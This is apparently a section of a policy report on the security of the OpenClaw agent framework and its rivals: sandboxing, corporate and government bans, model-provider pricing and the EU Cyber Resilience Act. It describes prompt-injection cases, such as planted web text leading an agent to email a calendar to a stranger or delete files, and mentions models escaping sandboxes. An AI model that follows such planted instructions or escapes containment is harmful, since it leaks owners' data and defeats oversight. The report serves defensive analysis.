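Gavriel Cohen created NanoClaw on the assumption that the agent may misbehave. Suppose the agent's owner sends the restaurant request from a phone. A small program on the owner's computer receives the message and passes it to an agent in a container. The container has its own files and includes only the parts of the owner's disk that the owner has listed. If the owner has shared a folder called "Bookings", the agent can use that folder but cannot reach the tax returns beside it. The model's requests and the commands they trigger stay inside the container, and the reply goes back to the phone.

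A second agent, say one for a family group chat, gets its own container with its own list of folders. If a message in the group manipulates that agent, the agent still can't open what the first one has saved.

An agent can't add folders to its own list, because the computer sets up the sharing before the container starts. In OpenClaw's February version, by contrast, the agent could change its own settings.

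NanoClaw's codebase is small enough that a competent programmer can read it in an afternoon and confirm that the container can access only the listed folders. Nobody can do that with a program as large as OpenClaw. Most owners won't read any code, so they benefit only if someone else does and reports what they find. NanoClaw also depends on the container software, which is much larger than NanoClaw.

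### Checks inside the program and walls around it

OpenClaw's protections are mostly checks inside the program. Before opening a file, for example, it checks whether the file is in a permitted folder. Unlike NanoClaw's list, this protection depends on every part of the program making the check correctly.

Folder permissions can fail when a permitted folder contains a shortcut to a file somewhere else. Version 2.0 checks for such shortcuts before it acts, but OpenClaw acknowledges that a path could change between the check and the action. In a container, this check is unnecessary because the other file isn't there.

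The developers acknowledge this. In their May roadmap, they wrote that their shared code for safe file access "is not a sandbox", since a plugin allowed to run commands can bypass it. They also acknowledge that although OpenClaw can send its connections through a filter that blocks private addresses, some programs it starts don't use the filter.

Checks inside the program can be more selective than a container. OpenClaw can distinguish a request to read an email from a request to send one, so it can allow the first and ask about the second. A container can detect only that a program is using the network. An owner who wants protection from both accidents and bad judgement needs both the internal checks and a container.

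Once switched on, OpenClaw's own sandbox is close to NanoClaw's. By default it creates one container for each agent, and it blocks containers from accessing certain locations, including the usual folders for login keys. If an owner asks for a sandboxed command and no sandbox is available, the command fails instead of running unprotected. The main technical difference is that only OpenClaw's tools run in the container, while its Gateway stays outside.

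The settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration* also block a sandboxed agent from using the browser and scheduled jobs, so it couldn't book the restaurant until its owner loosened them. NanoClaw's owners make the same choices about what to share, but their agents start inside a container and the owners add access, whereas most OpenClaw agents start with access to everything and their owners would have to take it away.

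The shared attack tests described earlier did not include NanoClaw, so the case for it rests on its design. The nearest evidence comes from Nanobot, another agent with a small codebase, which did much better than OpenClaw in one of those tests with a sandbox turned on.

### NemoClaw and other wrappers

NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with OpenShell, NVIDIA's program for running agents in isolation. The owner can write a policy in a file outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. Users keep OpenClaw's chat connections and skills, so NemoClaw avoids the problem that held Deno back.

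A wrapper also lets an organisation take updates from the popular project without maintaining its own copy. According to UNU's *From Laptop to Organization*, United Nations University did this with OpenClaw by putting the unmodified program in hardened containers and adding company logins, audit records and network isolation. The intended users include organisers of a weekend event who need 200 separate workspaces. Docker, the company behind the most common container software, sells similar sandboxes to anyone. They run both OpenClaw and NanoClaw, and Docker quotes Cohen in support of them.

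A wrapper doesn't fix the flaws in the framework inside it. In the test by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw did better than plain OpenClaw but worse than the two agents that weren't built on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw has since added support for NemoClaw's main component, OpenShell, which owners can choose as the sandbox in OpenClaw's own settings. The project tells people who already run OpenShell that OpenClaw "does not need to be wrapped in one". NVIDIA loses little by this, since it sells chips and has reason to want agents used widely. A small company that sold a wrapper would have lost its business.

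### What isolation can't stop

A container does little to limit what an agent can do with the accounts its owner has given it. If the restaurant's page contains an instruction to email the calendar to a stranger, and NanoClaw's agent may read the calendar and send email, the agent can follow the instruction without leaving its container.

| What planted text makes the agent try | OpenClaw's defaults | Container with one shared folder, web access and email |
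|---|---|---|
| Delete everything in the home folder | Possible | Blocked |
| Read tax returns kept outside the shared folder | Possible | Blocked |
| Delete the files in the shared folder | Possible | Possible unless the folder is read-only |
| Email the calendar to a stranger | Possible | Possible if the agent can read the calendar |

The table assumes that a program can't escape its container. Containers share the core of the computer's operating system, so a flaw there can let a program out.

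Docker's advertising illustrates the same point. The company promises that agents in its sandboxes "continue to open ports, access secrets, and execute multi-step tasks". Users want these capabilities, which are also most of what an attacker needs.

A problem in one container can spread to another through anything they share. Docker's sandboxes for supported agents load skills from a common store, which they can't change by default. Docker warns that if an owner lets one sandbox change the store, it can alter skills that the others load, including sandboxes with read-only access.

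These limits probably explain why NemoClaw beat OpenClaw in the test by Pirch and colleagues but only barely in the one by Niu and colleagues. Pirch's test included attacks on the agent's settings and logs, where isolation can help. Niu's mostly looked for leaks of passwords that the agent was allowed to read, and a container doesn't prevent those leaks.

Owners can reduce this kind of harm only by giving the agent less access or by requiring a person to approve certain actions. They could give the agent its own calendar, or an email account that lets it draft messages but not send them. These measures work about as well in OpenClaw as in NanoClaw.

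### What popularity did for OpenClaw's security

Popularity brought security work. Within six months of its first surge, OpenClaw had maintainers paid by several companies and a place in a professional audit programme. Companies pay for this work because they use OpenClaw or sell products that work with it. OpenAI's contribution is harder to attribute to popularity because Steinberger works there, though OpenAI hired him because of OpenClaw's success.

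The same popularity also slowed the work in some ways. Maintainers spent hundreds of hours on worthless reports that the project's fame attracted. New features came out every two days until July, and each release could bring new mistakes. Known flaws were still fixed quickly. The 15 that AISLE found had fixes within weeks, and the audit's findings had them by the time the results became public. For mistakes in code, growth seems to have helped more than it hurt, though there is no slower-growing version of OpenClaw to compare it with.

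The sandbox is a different case, because OpenClaw's developers had time to build it. A file in a copy of the project's code, dated 12 January 2026, already describes an optional sandbox that runs tools in Docker containers. That was two weeks before the project became famous, when it was still called Clawdbot. Eleven months later the sandbox has more options and fewer bugs, but it was still off by default when the documentation was last updated in September. The obstacle was users' reaction to an agent that can do less, as the five-day experiment with stricter tools in March showed. This makes the sandbox a fairly clear example of convenience crowding out safety.

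The January file also shows that OpenClaw didn't get the idea of containers from its rivals, most of which were built in response to its sudden fame. NVIDIA's influence is easier to trace, first through OpenShell and then through its work on Enterprise. OpenClaw's developers evidently watch Hermes Agent too, since they compare how the two products run code on remote machines. There is no comparable evidence that NanoClaw influenced OpenClaw. It may have made isolation more normal to ask for, but OpenClaw's developers don't credit it in their change records.

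npm took eighteen months to follow its rival pnpm in blocking install scripts by default, and NanoClaw has been available for less than a year, so OpenClaw may yet follow. Version 2.0 was the natural moment, though. It changed every part of the program, and owners already expected to redo some of their settings. The developers left the sandbox off.

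## How employers, platform owners and regulators change the choice

An employer can ban OpenClaw from its computers or allow it only in a sandbox. It has more reason to be strict than a hobbyist, whose accidents partly harm friends and contacts. If an employee's agent leaks the customer database, the company bears much of the loss. Model companies, operating system makers and governments can also set conditions, though not always for the sake of safety.

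### Company bans

The earliest bans on record came within two weeks of OpenClaw's first surge. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported on 9 February that three South Korean companies had restricted it: the messaging company Kakao, the second-hand marketplace Danggeun (known abroad as Karrot), and Naver, which runs the country's main search engine. Kakao confirmed that its notice covered the internal network and work devices, and said it wanted to protect company information. CloudOne Digital's undated *Company-Wide Security Alert* to staff went further and forbade the program on any laptop or server the company managed.

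The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) adds Meta to the list. That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than Kakao's own statement.

In February, Microsoft (2026) came close to advising employers to ban OpenClaw, calling it unsuitable for a standard personal or company workstation. It said organisations that insisted on trying it should use a separate machine, give the agent its own accounts, keep sensitive data away from it, and expect to wipe and rebuild the machine regularly. These restrictions would prevent the agent from doing much of what people install OpenClaw for.

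Nobody has published a count of companies with bans. The broadest statement is in the project's own September announcement of OpenClaw Enterprise, where Lin wrote that IT departments in most organisations ban such agents by default, and that the use of persistent agents was still limited almost a year after OpenClaw's launch. He gave no figures, and he was introducing a product meant to overcome the bans. Still, the admission is awkward for the project, and it is consistent with how rarely OpenClaw appears in surveys of company software. Bans can't fully explain that rarity, since many companies wrote their own agents for flexibility.

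### Use that employers can't see

Some employees presumably run OpenClaw anyway, but the evidence is indirect. Microsoft's February advice includes searches that security teams can run across their organization's computers to find the program and any skills installed from ClawHub. In May, Microsoft announced that OpenClaw would be the first local agent detected on Windows machines by Agent 365, its product for managing agents. The company evidently expected customers to find installations they hadn't approved, but it hasn't published how many they found.

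The searches look for "openclaw" and the project's two earlier names in commands and file names. They would miss a renamed copy, as well as an agent on an employee's home computer that reads work email.

In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, says most organisations with reasonably mature controls could block OpenClaw, but that refusing new tools without offering alternatives often leads staff to ignore the policy. He recommends a list of approved tools and a route for people who want to experiment. This is a practitioner's judgement, without data, and Sophos sells the detection software that a company would need to enforce a ban.

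A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose 50 employees run agents, each with a 5% chance a year of an incident that costs the company $100,000. The expected loss is $250,000 a year. If a ban makes 40 of them stop and ten carry on in secret, the loss falls to $50,000. The ban would leave the company no better off only if those ten, whose settings nobody could check, became five times as risky. So a ban can work quite well even if a fifth of users evade it. If the company instead offered an isolated agent with a 1% chance of an incident, and all 50 employees switched to it, the loss would also be $50,000, and they would keep their assistants. The comparison depends on how many people would keep using agents in secret and how many would accept the approved version, and nobody has measured either.

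### Model companies and the price of running an agent

OpenClaw needs a language model, and most owners rent one from a few companies. Two of those companies restricted OpenClaw in 2026, both because of computing costs.

Google acted first, in February, by cutting off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform. According to VentureBeat, Google said these users were drawing so many tokens through outside tools that service suffered for other customers, and some users claimed they had lost access to their Google accounts. Google restored access on 27 February but kept the rule against connecting such tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google's list of prohibited tools named OpenClaw, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Claude Code (a rival's commercial product). People who wanted to use these tools with Google's models had to pay by use.

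Anthropic made a similar change on 4 April. Its subscribers paid a flat $20 to $200 a month, and some ran agents that used hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond that, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic's own tools make requests cheaper by reusing text the model has already processed, which OpenClaw often didn't do. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that OpenClaw users could still use Claude but had to pay for what they used. Steinberger asked Anthropic to reconsider and published workarounds.

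In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would again cover outside agents, but through a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that customers replied angrily. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day the credit was due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits.

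Neither company's rule depended on how safe an agent was. A hardened alternative running on a Claude subscription would have cost Anthropic money in the same way. Usage-based pricing makes owners, instead of the model company, pay when an agent repeats a failed step all night, but it doesn't make them bear the harm when an agent leaks a friend's email.

The episode does show how much power these companies have. Within days, OpenClaw's users had to change how they paid, whereas advisories and warnings had led them to change few of their settings. A model company could in principle require a sandbox, or approval before an agent sends email, as a condition of cheap access. It would have trouble checking compliance, since the agent runs on the owner's computer and the owner could make it report anything.

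Model providers have begun to set safety conditions, but for other services. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November OpenAI reviews services that give users direct access to its models, such as routers, and requires them to maintain safeguards and investigate suspected violations. OpenRouter, which carries much of the traffic from Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, is one such service. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November has guidelines for agentic use and for software listed in Anthropic's directories, and allows the company to limit or suspend anyone who breaks its rules. Companies can probably enforce safety conditions more easily through directory listings, because they can inspect software before listing it.

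### What an operating system can require

Windows can restrict an agent even if its developers would not have chosen to. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer specifies what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits.

The preview offers two kinds of isolation. Process isolation limits a program to permitted files and websites while it runs in the owner's normal environment, which suits coding agents that must respond quickly. Session isolation gives the agent its own user account, desktop and clipboard. An agent that booked the restaurant from its own session couldn't read a password the owner had just copied, and the computer's records would show that the agent, not the owner, had submitted the form. Microsoft's first release supports only sessions without a visible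 desktop. The company also plans a stronger barrier, based on small virtual machines, because researchers have found language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

According to the June announcement, OpenClaw was already running its Gateway on Windows through MXC, four months after Microsoft had advised against running the program on an ordinary workstation. Hermes Agent and NVIDIA's OpenShell were to follow. Neither OpenClaw nor Hermes Agent had to give up its skills or its users to get this protection, so it avoids the problem that held Deno back. Microsoft, which has its own reasons to want agents on Windows, paid to build it.

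An employer can go further and use Microsoft's management tools to require isolation on every company machine. It can also move agents off employees' computers and onto rented machines in Microsoft's cloud, which it can discard after a break-in. Hobbyists at home have no employer to impose these protections, so the platform's default settings determine how well they are protected. In July, for example, GitHub turned off install scripts by default for everyone who upgraded npm.

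### Warnings from governments

On 12 February, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned individuals and organisations against OpenClaw and similar experimental agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, it said such tools may not meet basic security requirements and advised against using them on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. The authority can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, search its premises or fine it. Those powers come from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which exempts purely personal and household activity. The authority could therefore fine a clinic for connecting OpenClaw to patients' email, but not a patient for connecting it to a private inbox.

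Members of the Dutch parliament asked the government about the warning. In a written answer published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It said great autonomy and the ability to operate other software could create such risks. It also said the Digital Services Act may matter for very large online platforms and search engines. These duties fall on large companies around the framework and would not make OpenClaw change a default.

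China went from warnings to restrictions in March. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several were told to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Two sources confirmed the warnings to Reuters.

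Other Chinese bodies told people how to use OpenClaw more safely. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes "six dos and six don'ts" from the industry ministry's vulnerability database, including using official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and granting as few permissions as possible. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions a separate warning from the central bank about AI in finance. Meanwhile, Reuters noted that several local governments in manufacturing and technology centres were promoting OpenClaw.

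Some people uninstalled OpenClaw, and The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that sellers on Chinese resale sites began charging to remove it. But OpenClaw's second surge also happened in March and came from China, and the warnings were partly a response to it. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* likewise describes use as still growing despite widespread warnings. Nobody can tell how many people the warnings put off without knowing how fast OpenClaw would have grown without them.

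Singapore chose advice over bans. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a case study on experimenting with OpenClaw, based on the experience of companies such as Grab and Tencent. According to the case study, the program has limited built-in controls and users must add their own. In its wider framework for agents, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's tools in advance and have a person oversee risky or irreversible actions.

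Among the authorities, China's national cyber emergency team came closest to addressing defaults. It blamed OpenClaw's weak default settings together with its extensive access to the computer. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed the advisory in Thailand on 16 March. Eight days earlier, OpenClaw's developers had withdrawn their stricter default for new installations, and they didn't restore it after the warning.

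### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. These products must come with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the maker's risk assessment shows that these requirements apply. The maker must also supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Breaking the main rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

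These duties fall on the "manufacturer", meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The duties still apply to a free product if it is part of a business, for example if the company earns money from other services through it. The Act doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, or volunteers who contribute code to it. Hosting software in an open registry doesn't by itself count as supplying it, so ClawHub wouldn't have these duties for skills merely because it lists them.

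The "open-source software steward" falls between the two. It is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but isn't the software's manufacturer. The category suits foundations. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some exploited flaws and serious incidents, but the authorities can't fine it.

| Who | Likely position under the Act | Main duties |
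|---|---|---|
| A company that sells an agent built on OpenClaw | Manufacturer | Secure defaults, updates, reporting, possible fines |
| The OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | Security policy, cooperation, limited reporting |
| A hobbyist who gives a framework away | Outside | None |
| An insurer that uses its own agent internally | Outside, because it supplies no product | None under this Act |

The foundation's position could change if it began to earn money from the software, though company donations alone don't make a project commercial. The Act probably wouldn't have applied to OpenClaw at all in its first weeks, when it spread fastest, because it was then one man's unpaid project and a steward has to be an organisation.

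Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Most other duties, including secure defaults, start on 11 December 2027.

Prompt injection will be a hard case for regulators. OpenClaw's maintainers don't usually count it as a flaw on its own, but the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that an attacker can exploit, which seems to include an agent's susceptibility to planted text. Under a strict reading, nobody could sell an agent that reads the web. Regulators are more likely to ask whether the manufacturer limited the harm, which would make the sandbox and the approval prompts very important.

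### Who pays for the extra security

The Act's costs could fall harder on a safer rival than on the framework it competes with. If the assessments, paperwork and reporting cost €100,000 a year whatever a product's size, a company with 100,000 customers would pay €1 per customer, and one with 500 would pay €200. A small firm that sells a hardened agent is a manufacturer and must pay these costs, although the Act spares very small companies fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The OpenClaw Foundation, with far more users, has only a steward's duties. A volunteer who gives a hardened agent away has no duties under the Act, so the burden falls on firms that try to sell safer products.

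The same rules could also lead companies to repair OpenClaw. A manufacturer has to check the outside components it uses. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would have a legal duty to do work that NVIDIA and Tencent now do by choice. Most of the duties are still a year away, so there are no results to judge.

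Company buyers have already prompted work on security. Lin writes that organisations' main request was for stronger common standards of security and governance, and OpenAI, Red Hat and NVIDIA have assigned engineers to meet it. Refusals by IT departments therefore seem to have led to more security work than any government warning did. But most of that work goes into the Enterprise edition, and people who install the personal edition have no IT department to block it.
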